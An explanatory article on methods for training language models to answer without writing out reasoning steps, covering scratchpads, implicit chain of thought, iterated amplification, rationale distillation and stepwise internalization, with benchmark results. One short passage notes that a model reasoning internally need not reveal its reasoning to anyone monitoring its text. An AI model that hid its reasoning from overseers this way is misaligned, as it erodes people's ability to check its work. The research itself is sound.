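# Training Language Models to Reason Without Writing Out the Steps

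## What does it mean to internalize reasoning steps?

Internalizing reasoning steps means training a language model on worked solutions and then having it answer without writing out a solution first. On hard problems, models usually write intermediate steps as ordinary text before giving the answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought (CoT) or reasoning trace. It makes answers more reliable but takes time and money to produce, so several research groups have tried to build models that internalize the steps. The network then has to do internally what the written steps did.

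### Tokens, layers and forward passes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 (2020) had 96 layers. In the standard account, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, each layer adds two corrections to the vector at each position in the text. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. A layer's vector at one position is called a hidden state.

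After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one. A single run from the input to a predicted token is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model adds each new token to the text and runs again.

The chosen token holds much less information than the vector that produced it. According to *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026), a hidden state may represent several plausible next steps, or uncertainty about which one is right, and the model discards all of this when it chooses a token. This slightly overstates the loss, because later positions can still use earlier vectors through attention. But each layer reads only the earlier vectors at its own level, as the formal outline in *Think before you speak* (2023) shows. In an ordinary model, the written token is the only information passed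 from the top layer back to the bottom.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, so that the right tokens become more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a narrower set of examples.

### Why written steps help

A language model has the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one, so a model that must answer in one forward pass cannot spend more computation on a harder problem. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested this was one reason why models of the time could write passable code but could not add long numbers. Without changing the network's architecture, they fine-tuned models to write out long addition digit by digit, with the carries, in text they called a scratchpad. The training problems had up to eight digits. Models above a certain size learned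 to add this way, and they partly managed nine- and ten-digit sums as well. Models trained only on problems and answers failed even at the largest size in the experiment, about a billion weights.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) got a similar effect without any training, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model gave 27 when it answered directly, but 9 when it first wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

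Two of their control experiments test what the steps contribute. In one, the model wrote one dot for each character in the equation it needed, then answered. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than answering directly. So the benefit came from intermediate results the model had written before it answered, not merely from extra forward passes or from being reminded of relevant knowledge. The models had not been trained to use dots, though, so the experiment doesn't show what a model could learn to do with them.

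### Two roles for the same steps

Long multiplication shows what is at stake in removing the steps. To multiply 12 by 34 on paper, one multiplies 12 by 4 to get 48, multiplies 12 by 30 to get 360, and adds the two:

12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408

A model that answers directly writes "408" right after "12 × 34 =", with no intermediate steps. Unless it has memorized the answer or uses another method, it still has to compute the partial products internally.

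Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, use this example to separate two uses of written steps. During training, the steps serve as supervision. They show the model how to get from question to answer, and it can learn from each digit of 48 and 360 that it gets right or wrong. After training, the steps serve as a scratchpad where the model can keep 48 while working out 360. Only this second use requires the trained model to write anything, and Deng et al. propose that hidden states can replace the scratchpad. The written steps would still provide supervision during training.

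Their baselines with GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million weights, show how much the supervision matters. Fine-tuned on questions and answers alone, the model got 29% of four-digit by four-digit multiplications right and 1% of five-digit ones. Fine-tuned to write the steps, it got every problem of both sizes right. But the better model both saw the steps in training and wrote them in the test, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Separating them takes a different setup, which *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) had defined the year before.

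| Setting | Steps shown in training | Steps written in use | Output for 12 × 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | yes | yes | 48 + 360 = 408 |
| No-CoT | no | no | 408 |
| Implicit CoT | yes | no | 408 |

In symbols, let x be the question, z the written steps and y the answer. A no-CoT model learns P(y | x), the probability of the answer given the question. An explicit-CoT model learns P(z | x) and P(y | x, z): first the steps given the question, then the answer given both. For implicit CoT, the 2023 paper replaces z with an unwritten internal state ẑ and sums over the values it might take:

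P(y | x) ≈ ∫ P(ẑ | x) P(y | x, ẑ) dẑ

The formula describes what is intended, but it does not require ẑ to contain anything a person would recognize as 48 or 360. In that paper's method, the last stage of training rewards only the correct answer, so the internal procedure can drift from the one in the examples. An implicit-CoT model and a no-CoT model look exactly alike from the outside, and the difference is in how they were trained.

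Evaluators also use "no-CoT" more loosely, to describe making an existing commercial model answer immediately, even though the model may have trained on any amount of written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the term this way and blocks written reasoning with prompts and restrictions on the output format. For a baseline trained for comparison, "no-CoT" means that the steps were absent from training as well.

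### Why leave the steps out

The most obvious reason to internalize reasoning steps is that writing them out takes time and computation. Each written token requires another forward pass, and the passes must run one after another. In the 2023 experiments, models generated 5 to 30 times as many tokens when they wrote out their steps. For nine-digit by nine-digit multiplication, Deng and colleagues count 246 tokens of working between a 19-token question and a 19-token answer, and a model that skips the working responds about 11 times faster.

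A more contested reason is that language may be a poor medium for reasoning. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, argue that most tokens in a chain of thought serve fluency and a few require real planning, yet the network spends nearly the same computation on each. They also cite brain imaging in which language regions stay largely inactive while people reason. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Beyond Language*, add that some ideas are hard to put into exact words, so forcing them into a fixed vocabulary loses information. A later survey, *The Latent Space* (2026), describes much of the written chain as redundant because pretrained models already encode a good deal of reasoning in their hidden states.

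*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares how much information a token and a hidden state can hold. One token carries about 15 bits, enough to pick one item from a vocabulary of some 33,000. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each holds 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. A network is unlikely to use all of those bits reliably, so *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) counts only the bits per dimension that survive noise and rounding. Even with one reliable bit per dimension, the hidden state could hold about 170 times as much as a token. This extra capacity doesn't show that a trained model uses it to carry useful information.

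A narrow channel also has benefits. Nye and colleagues argued that the scratchpad helps partly because the model must commit to a definite token at each step, and rounding to the nearest symbol stops small errors from building up. A carry of 1 is exactly 1 when the model reads it back, whereas a vector that means roughly 1 can keep drifting. There is also some evidence that writing the steps in words helps. When Wei and colleagues had models write only an equation before the answer, it helped on problems of one or two steps but did little on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems where much of the difficulty is turning the story into an equation. The brain-imaging argument seems the weakest of the set because it concerns people, who do not learn to think by predicting text.

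Internalizing reasoning steps can make a model harder to monitor as well as less accurate. Wei and colleagues valued the chain of thought partly because it suggests how a model may have reached its answer. Redwood Research notes that a model that can reason without writing does not have to reveal its reasoning to anyone who monitors the text.

### An older version of the idea

The idea of solving a problem in pieces and then training a model to skip the pieces is older than chain-of-thought prompting. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it under the name iterated amplification. It was meant mainly for training AI, rather than for speed, on tasks too large for a person to perform or even judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system.

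A person who cannot judge the designs outright can still split the question. Which design is more useful? Which costs more? What could go wrong with each? The question about cost splits again, into construction, maintenance and disruption, and so on down a tree until the questions are small enough to answer. In the scheme, a human expert H receives a question Q and poses subquestions, copies of the current model X answer them, and H combines the results into an answer A. The authors call this team Amplify^H(X). They then train X on the pair (Q, A), leaving out the subquestions, so that it learns to produce alone and directly what the team produced together. The improved X joins the next team, which can take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. (To spare the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate H and generates most of the training data.)

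One of the paper's test problems illustrates this compression. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model must say where item x ends up after 40 applications of the rule. This question can be split into asking where x is after 20 applications, and then where that item is after another 20. Early in training, the model can answer only the shortest versions of the question. Once it can answer directly for 20 applications, the team can answer for 40 by combining two such answers. The model then trains on the team's answers until it can answer for 40 without first finding the halfway point.

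The paper describes the tree as "discarded as an artifact of training" and expects that the procedure the model learns will generally not mirror it. The paper presents this as an advantage, since splitting a problem into independent parts is often an inefficient way to solve it.

Their evidence was limited to five toy tasks of this kind, with a hand-written program in place of the human expert. The model learned these tasks almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. OpenAI's account for general readers, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as being in its very early stages.

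Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that searches through many possible continuations before it moves, then trains its network to guess the result of the search directly. Cotra calls the search amplification and the training distillation. A chain of thought fits the same pattern, with written reasoning in place of the search. In *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), the AI company Deep Cogito reports using iterated distillation and amplification to put the results of written reasoning back into a language model's weights. Its largest model still writes out reasoning, but the company says the chains are 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

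In implicit CoT, Deng and co-authors train the model on the steps themselves, laid out in order after the question. In iterated amplification, Christiano's model is trained only on questions and final answers, so the decomposition affects it indirectly, through the quality of those answers. The scheme works only if the training set also covers the subquestions as separate questions. For example, the model has already learned to answer for 20 applications by the time it answers for 40 in a single step.

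### Four families of method

Current methods differ mainly in what replaces the written steps. Some use rationales, the written explanations attached to training examples, only during training, and the model then answers directly when used. Stepwise internalization, introduced by Deng and colleagues in 2024, removes the steps a few tokens at a time during fine-tuning until only the question and answer remain. In Coconut, a continuous latent reasoning system by Hao and colleagues, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of a written token. Other designs give the network more computation before it answers, either by running the same layers several times or by adding positions that hold no words, such as the pause tokens in *Think before you speak*.

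## Can written reasoning be used in training only?

The simplest way to remove written steps is to train the model on them and then ask it only for the answer. This often works for classification, commonsense questions and product recommendations, where models trained this way sometimes beat models that write out their reasoning. It has done badly on grade-school mathematics. The methods differ mainly in where they put the rationale relative to the answer.

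### Labels and rationales as two tasks

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues used a large model's explanations to train much smaller ones. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, wrote a rationale for each training question. T5 models, with 220 million to 11 billion weights, then learned to predict the answer and the rationale as two separate tasks, with a prefix on the input marking which one to produce. One example question is how much more carpet a homeowner needs for a room of 11 feet by 15 feet if she already has 16 square feet. The answer is the expression (11 × 15) − 16, and the rationale gives the formula for area, length times width.

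Training adjusts the weights to reduce a single loss with two parts:

L = L_label + λ·L_rationale

Each part of the loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the training examples. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct tokens. λ sets how much the rationales count, and at λ = 0 the method is ordinary fine-tuning. Both parts change the same weights, but the model never reads the rationale when it predicts the label, so it can answer without one after training.

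The gains in accuracy were uneven. The smallest T5 rose from 43.6% to 49.6% on ANLI, where the model judges whether one statement follows from another, and from 62.6% to 65.5% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. It gained only about one point on CommonsenseQA and on e-SNLI, another inference benchmark. The savings in data were larger. When trained with rationales on 12.5% of the e-SNLI examples, the model beat ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset. It needed 25% of the examples to do the same on ANLI, 75% on CommonsenseQA and 80% of SVAMP's 800 or so examples. The SVAMP result is weaker evidence about arithmetic than it looks, because a label like the one in the carpet example leaves the calculation undone.

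Hsieh and colleagues also tried having the model write the rationale and then the label as one output. On ANLI, this did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and on CommonsenseQA it did slightly worse.

### Keeping only the answers

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu, Xu and colleagues discarded the written steps before training began. The title borrows psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, automatic thinking (System 1). The researchers first had Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat answer unlabeled questions using a slow procedure that produces intermediate text. They sampled several answers to each question, kept the one that most samples agreed on, and dropped questions with no majority. Where the task was to pick the better of two chatbot responses, they swapped the order and dropped the pair if the winner changed. Then they fine-tuned the same model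 on the remaining questions and answers, so the steps could affect the weights only through the answers they had led to.

| Slow procedure | Task | Direct answer | Slow procedure used | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond | Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase and Respond | Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| System 2 Attention | Trivia with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
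| Branch-Solve-Merge | Judging chatbot responses (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Chain of thought | GSM8K word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

Rephrase and Respond has the model restate the question before answering it. System 2 Attention rewrites the prompt to remove bias and irrelevant material. Branch-Solve-Merge lists criteria for a good response, scores each one separately and averages the scores. This took about 2,100 tokens per judgment, compared with four for the distilled judge.

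On the last-letter task, the student scored 98% although its teacher scored only 44.5%. Filtering explains part of this gap, since the student reached only 87.5% without it. Practice on a narrow task explains more. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own direct answers, filtered the same way, its score rose from 30% to 69.5% without the slow procedure. The coin-flip task gives clearer evidence that the slow procedure helps. The same control scored 54.5% on it, slightly below the untrained model, so the gain to 75.7% must have come from the slow procedure.

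The method failed on GSM8K. After training on 7,461 questions and answers, the model was no better at answering directly than before. Only 57% of the training answers were correct, which may partly explain the failure. But a model also learns little from an answer alone when reaching it takes several intermediate results. The training set contained only whole problems, whereas iterated amplification also trains on subquestions.

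### Putting the rationale after the answer

A language model writes from left to right, so text after an answer cannot influence that answer. In training, though, both adjust the same weights, so the later text can affect the answers the model learns to give. Developers can therefore train a model to answer first and explain afterwards, then stop it after the answer when it is in use. Wei and colleagues found that reasoning written after the answer did not help, but they only prompted the model and did not train it.

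*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) compared training with a rationale before the answer to training with one after it. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given each question with its correct answer and wrote a rationale. The researchers then trained three small models (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on three multiple-choice benchmarks of everyday knowledge and reasoning. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, training with the rationale before the answer gave better results than training without one, and putting it after the answer gave the best results.

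They then damaged the rationales to find out which parts mattered. These are the results for GPT-2, in percent correct:

| Text after the answer in training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Full rationale | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Same words in random order | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| The 15 most influential tokens | 71.3 | 74.9 | 71.3 |
| 15 words similar to the answer | 63.8 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

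Word order hardly mattered. In one QuaRel question, a nerd and a bodybuilder pitch a baseball, and the model must pick who throws faster. The full rationale is a sentence about strength. Wadhwa and colleagues found the most influential tokens with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token affects the model's answer. These tokens, which include "body builders", "more", "strength", "throw" and "faster", worked as well as the full sentence, even when scrambled. Words that people picked as important helped less, at 67.1% on QuaRel, and words that were only close in meaning to the answer barely helped.

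Randomly blanking out tokens had a similar effect. When the rationale came after the answer, some benefit remained until more than about 60% of its tokens were blanked out. When the rationale came first, blanking out 60% made the model worse than one trained without rationales, and shuffling lowered GPT-2's score on QuaRel to 32.9%. A model trained to write a damaged rationale before answering also has to write one when it is used. Many of the models trained on heavily blanked rationales kept producing blanks, often until they reached the length limit.

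The training also changed how the model reached its answers. Wadhwa and colleagues examined GPT-2's predictions at each layer on questions it got right under every kind of training. The model usually gave the correct label a probability above 0.6 by layer 32 when trained with rationales after the answer, but not until layer 44 when trained without rationales. But the tasks were all short questions about everyday matters, so the shuffling result may not carry over to long multiplication, where the order of the steps matters a great deal.

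Su, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same effect of order in medicine. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, they trained models to predict from a person's health history whether that person would be diagnosed with dementia within five years. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks someone who will be diagnosed above someone who won't. Guessing scores 0.5. Across 504 configurations, models trained on the label alone averaged 0.734, while models trained to write a rationale first averaged about 0.60. In a separate experiment on order, moving the same rationale after the label raised one model from 0.738 to 0.814 and another from 0.676 to 0.788, both slightly above label-only training. That small advantage is less certain than the harm from putting the rationale first, because the test set had only 853 people and one of the models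 lost its advantage on a second measure.

A clinical expert rated the rationales as accurate, and putting five worked examples with rationales in the prompt improved predictions by models that had no extra training, so bad rationales do not seem to be the cause. The more likely problem is that the rationales came from a model that had been given the outcome. The label therefore follows an explanation based on the right answer during training, but in use it follows the trained model's own explanation, which may support the wrong answer.

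A study of navigation, *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), reports that models trained to choose an action and then explain it improved, although the explanation did not influence the action. Models that reasoned first relied on their reasoning but did no better than models trained without any. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) applies the training loss only to the justification that follows the answer, and still reports better answers, including on subjects outside the training data.

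*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) tests reasoning dropout on robot controllers. This method randomly leaves the written reasoning out of training examples, so the controller learns to act with or without it. On LIBERO-90, a simulated benchmark, the controller completed about 90% of tasks without writing out its reasoning, as many as the version that did. On physical robots, controllers that wrote out their reasoning performed best, but those that skipped it were about three times as fast.

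### Helpful text that the model reads but never learns to write

Hsieh's models learn to write the rationale but never read it before answering. In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) instead put helpful text in the prompt for the model to read. They calculated the loss only on what comes after it, so the model isn't trained to write that text. They call this context-enhanced learning.

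The test task was an artificial cipher with five stages. Each stage shifts the string by one character, then replaces each pair of characters with another pair according to a phrasebook. Every output character depends on ten input characters, which makes the rules very hard to work out from inputs and outputs alone. During training, each prompt included the phrasebook entries needed for its example, with some left out at random. In the most efficient schedule, the share left out rose from none to all over the first 60% of training.

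A Llama model with 3 billion weights learned the cipher from about a tenth of the examples that ordinary fine-tuning needed, and could then translate new strings without a phrasebook in the prompt. Even leaving out a constant 20% of the phrasebook's entries during training was enough for perfect accuracy. Training with the full phrasebook failed because the model never had to learn the entries. Training with incorrect entries also failed.

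The paper attributes the benefit to a better gradient, the signal that sets how training changes each weight. If only one entry is missing from the prompt, an error in the output points fairly directly to that entry, but if all of them are missing, the error could come from anywhere. The paper proves a version of this for a simplified network, where n is the number of characters in each alphabet and d is the number of stages. Learning from inputs and outputs alone takes an amount of data that grows at least as fast as n^Ω(d), which is exponential in the number of stages. With the phrasebooks, a search procedure needs only about n⁶·d·log d. For gradient descent, the method used to train language models, the paper proves a comparable result for two stages only.

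The trained model could use the phrasebooks, but it was hard to get it to reproduce their contents. When given the first half of an entry from one of the first four phrasebooks and set to choose its most likely tokens, it never completed the entry correctly. When the researchers restricted its output to the right alphabet, it succeeded 1.7% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

These results come with conditions. The phrasebooks are reference material, not worked solutions. The model also produced a fixed number of blank thinking tokens before its answer, which gave it more computation than a model that answers at once. Zhu and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real mathematics or programming.

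### A reasoning module for training only

Recommendation systems have to respond to shoppers quickly, which gives them a practical reason to avoid written reasoning. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentRec, which predicts a shopper's next purchase from earlier ones. Each product has a four-token code, and a language model with 1.7 billion weights predicts the code of the next purchase.

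During training, a small module converts the model's last hidden state into a suitable input and feeds it back for another pass. After each pass, the model has to predict the first token of the product's code. With K passes, the loss is

L = L_CE + λ·(1/K)·Σ ℓ_k

where L_CE is the ordinary loss on the whole code, ℓ_k is the penalty for a poor prediction of the first token after pass k, and λ is 0.1. The penalty is more lenient on early passes. The best results came from training with two passes. Before deployment, the developers can discard the module, and the model then predicts the code directly.

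The comparison model trained on rationales written by GPT-4. It wrote 128 tokens for each recommendation and took 10.8 seconds, while LatentRec took 0.59 seconds. LatentRec also put the right product in its top ten 4.0% to 5.0% more often on three Amazon datasets. These are relative gains on low rates. For beauty products, the rate rose from 6.25% to 6.56%, or about 70 more shoppers out of 22,400. HGN, a recommender that does not use a language model, reached 6.30%.

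Most of the improvement came from the penalty after each pass. Further fine-tuning alone gave 6.29%, adding the module without the penalty gave 6.33%, and adding the penalty gave 6.56%. Written rationales were unnecessary for this result, since a model that had never trained on them also reached 6.56%. They mattered only if the model kept running the passes after training. With 16 passes, accuracy fell 11% in the model without rationale training and at most 3.4% in the model with it. LatentRec is therefore evidence that supervising intermediate steps can help a model that later skips them, but not that those steps need to contain reasoning.

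*Rethinking Latent Reasoning for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender that uses an extra encoder and prediction head only during training, but still adds a fixed set of thought tokens to every request. It had the best reported results on all 24 main measures.

### What does the rationale contribute?

One explanation is regularization, meaning that having to predict any second target may keep a model from fitting accidents in its training data. LatentRec fits this explanation best, since its extra target just repeats the start of the answer. The commonsense results fit it poorly. If any extra target would do, words similar to the answer should have helped GPT-2 about as much as words from the rationale. Extra computation does not fully explain the benefit either. When Wadhwa and colleagues put meaningless tokens before the answer, GPT-2 improved somewhat, but it levelled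 off at about 11 tokens and never matched a model trained on rationales. In the robot experiments, thinking tokens brought no improvement.

A second explanation is that rationales carry information about how questions and answers are connected. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, made this precise. Suppose a learner has to find the true rule among many candidates, and some wrong rule gives wrong answers on a fraction ε of inputs. From answers alone, it takes about 1/ε examples to catch the wrong rule. Written steps can expose it sooner, because a wrong rule may reach the right answer by visibly different steps. The theory measures this with a quantity called CoT information:

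I(ε) = the smallest value of −log P(h matches the true rule in both steps and answer)

I(ε) is the smallest such value over all candidate rules h that give wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The number of examples needed falls from roughly d/ε to d/I(ε), where d measures the size of the candidate set. For example, suppose ε = 1% and every such rule differs from the true one, in its steps or its answer, on at least half of inputs. Then I(ε) is at least log 2, or 0.69, and the learner needs about 70 times fewer examples.

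In this theory, steps can never hurt, because two rules cannot agree on both the steps and the answer more often than they agree on the answer alone. The dementia models got worse only when they had to write a rationale before predicting, which adds a new source of error. The theory counts only the examples needed to identify the right rule and does not cover whether a network can apply that rule without writing anything down.

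The information explanation accounts for most of the commonsense results. For example, the words "strength" and "faster" link a bodybuilder to a fast pitch in any order. The explanation also fits Hsieh and colleagues' finding that rationales from a weaker teacher with 20 billion weights helped less than PaLM's, and hardly helped at all on SVAMP.

The strongest possible claim is that the rationale teaches a procedure that the model then carries out internally. The shuffling experiments count against this for commonsense questions, since a scrambled procedure should be useless. The best evidence for the claim comes from the cipher. By moving groups of layers from the trained model into the starting model, Zhu and colleagues traced each phrasebook to a few neighboring layers, and these groups followed the order of the stages. But the researchers had already taught the model to work through the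 stages on other random ciphers, using established methods for internalizing a chain of thought, including Deng and colleagues' gradual deletion of steps, so the model did not learn this from the phrasebooks.

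## How does removing the steps gradually work?

Stepwise internalization starts with a model that already writes out its steps, then gradually deletes those steps during training. After each deletion, the model only has to learn to do without a little more of the text. In 2024, researchers used this method to train GPT-2 Small to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps, whereas training on questions and answers alone mostly fails at four digits. Stepwise internalization replaced a more complicated method in which one network learned to reproduce another's hidden states. Researchers have since developed both ideas further.

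### Copying a teacher's hidden states

A model that writes out its steps reasons "horizontally", from one token to the next. In 2023, Deng and colleagues tried to make a model do the same reasoning "vertically", from one layer to the next within a forward pass. They used knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs or hidden states of another. Their system has three networks with the same number of layers. A teacher writes out the steps, an emulator predicts the teacher's hidden states from the question alone, and a student uses those predictions to produce an answer.

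The teacher produces a hidden state at every layer for every token of its working, which makes a grid of L layers by N tokens. The emulator has room for only one vector per layer, so Deng and colleagues kept the diagonal of the grid. If the spacing is d tokens, the vector for layer l comes from token number

n_l = min(⌊1 + d(l − 1)⌋, N)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first vector is easy to predict because it involves one token and one layer, and each later vector reflects more of the working. On four-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small reached 100% validation accuracy with the diagonal, 84.4% with the top row of the grid and 57.6% with the bottom row. With the first column it reached only 29.9%, about the same as a model that never saw any steps. That column belongs to a marker placed before the working, so it contains none of the steps.

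Training has three phases. The student first learns to answer with the teacher's real vectors inserted into its layers just after the question. The emulator then learns to predict those vectors by minimizing the squared distance Σ‖z_l − ẑ_l‖², where z_l is the teacher's vector and ẑ_l is the prediction. Finally, the researchers connect the two networks and train them together on the answer alone.

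Word problems complicate the second phase because they often have several correct solutions. If a person owns 30 history books and 25 literature books, the solution may be written as 30 + 25 or 25 + 30. An emulator that minimizes squared distance will predict the average of the two solutions' hidden states, which matches neither. Deng and colleagues therefore had the emulator predict a separate vector for each possible token of the solution, along with the token's probability. This raised GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy on word problems from 11.2% to 20.2%.

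The last phase mattered just as much. GPT-2 Medium scored 9.4% when the researchers connected the two networks without further training, 13.0% when they trained only the student, and 21.9% when they trained both. The emulator's most probable tokens resembled the teacher's written steps before this phase but were no longer interpretable afterwards.

GPT-2 Small got 97% of four-digit multiplications right with this method but only 10% of five-digit ones. GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers instead of 12, got 96% of the five-digit problems right. Deng and colleagues suggested that a model might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations. The system was about 30% slower than a no-CoT model, because the emulator has to run before the student can answer.

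### Deleting the steps from the left

For stepwise internalization in 2024, Deng and colleagues needed neither a teacher nor an emulator. A single model first learns to write the steps z₁, z₂, …, z_m and the answer y after the question x. The loss is

−log P(y, z_{1:m} | x)

where z_{1:m} means all the tokens of the working from the first to the last. This is ordinary training on worked solutions. The researchers then delete tokens from the start of the working. If s(t) is the number of tokens deleted by training step t, the loss becomes

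−log P(y, z_{1+min(s(t), m):m} | x)

After ten deletions, for example, the model has to write the working from the eleventh token onward, then the answer. The "min" is needed because worked solutions differ in length, and one with m tokens cannot lose more than m. Once all the working tokens are gone, the loss is −log P(y | x), the same as for a no-CoT model. The last stage is therefore the same as direct training, except that it starts from weights that already solve nearly the same problem.

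The number of deletions grows at a constant rate:

s(t) = ⌊Δ · t / T⌋

T is the number of training steps in an epoch (one pass through the training data), and Δ is the number of tokens deleted per epoch, which was 8 for multiplication. With 808,000 training problems in batches of 32, the model had about 3,200 training steps to adjust to each deleted token. Removing the 246 tokens of working for a nine-digit problem took about 31 epochs.

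Deng and colleagues write every number with its digits reversed, which makes the digits easier to predict in order. In the small example 12 × 34, the question becomes "2 1 × 4 3", the partial products 48 and 360 become "8 4" and "0 6 3", and the answer 408 becomes "8 0 4".

| Stage | Working the model writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
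| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

By stage 2, the model no longer writes 48, but it still writes 360 and can refer back to it. To reach 408, it has to add the missing 48 internally. Training then gradually removes the digits of 360, until at stage 6 the model has to answer straight after the question.

Each deletion makes the loss jump, which can destabilize training. The instability comes partly from AdamW, the optimizer that updates the model's weights. AdamW scales its updates using running estimates built up from earlier gradients, and a sudden change in the loss makes those estimates misleading. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the estimates each time they remove another token.

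The other cause is that the model has never practiced without the token it has just lost. A technique called removal smoothing gives it some practice in advance by sometimes deleting o extra tokens, where

P(o) ∝ exp(−λo)

With λ = 4, extra deletions happen about 2% of the time. A larger λ makes them rarer, and an infinite λ turns smoothing off.

### What happens when a part is missing

Deng and colleagues tested each part of the method on seven-digit multiplication, where the intermediate steps take up 148 tokens. With the full method, accuracy briefly fell to zero during training, then recovered. Without removal smoothing, it fell to zero after about 50 deletions and never recovered. Without the optimizer resets, the same thing happened after about 100. Training also failed when they deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8.

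Deleting from the right, so that the end of the working disappears first, gave much worse results. The researchers suspect this is because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the final steps are missing, the model has to work them out in the few positions between the remaining text and the answer, whereas it can spread the work of missing first steps over all the positions of the question.

These comparisons show one training run for each variant, and chance strongly affects the results. Two runs on nine-digit multiplication differed only in their random seed, yet one model solved the task after all the steps were removed and the other failed. The experiments therefore show that training can collapse when a part is missing, but not how often it does.

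The format of the intermediate steps seems to matter less. When the researchers arranged the partial sums as a binary tree, GPT-2 Small still got 95% of nine-digit problems right. Keeping the original position numbers after each deletion made training more stable but did not noticeably change the final accuracy.

### Results on multiplication

All the results below are for GPT-2 Small, in percent correct. The researchers did not test hidden-state distillation on seven or nine digits.

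| Method | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No-CoT | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden-state distillation | 97 | 10 | – | – |
| Stepwise internalization | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |

The small differences in the last row probably come from random variation between runs, since nine-digit problems are not easier than five-digit ones. The nine-digit model answers as fast as a no-CoT model, which is 11 times as fast as explicit CoT.

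The five-digit results also cast doubt on the earlier explanation about layers. The same 12-layer network scored 10% with hidden-state distillation and 95% with stepwise internalization, so it had enough layers for the task. A more likely problem is that hidden-state distillation put all the reasoning into one position after the question, while stepwise internalization lets the model use every position.

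In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model by gradually removing the written steps, and it got every four-digit multiplication problem right. Models trained with standard fine-tuning got less than 1% right, even with 12 layers. The two-layer model stores products of digit pairs at earlier positions and retrieves them when it writes the answer.

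*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on tasks that require updating a state many times, such as keeping a running total modulo n. For a fixed number of weights, wide networks internalized the steps more reliably than deep ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each written step moves into its own layer.

The method reached its limit at eleven digits, where GPT-2 Small got none of the problems right after all the steps had been deleted. A version saved partway through training, which still wrote out some of the steps, got more than 70% right and ran four times as fast as explicit CoT. Developers can therefore stop the deletions early when a task is too hard for the model to internalize completely.

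Larger numbers also need much more training. Deng and colleagues say the working grows exponentially with the number of digits, but their token counts (46, 74, 148 and 246) are close to three times the square of the number of digits. Deleting eight tokens per epoch removes the working in about 6 epochs for four-digit numbers and 31 for nine-digit numbers.

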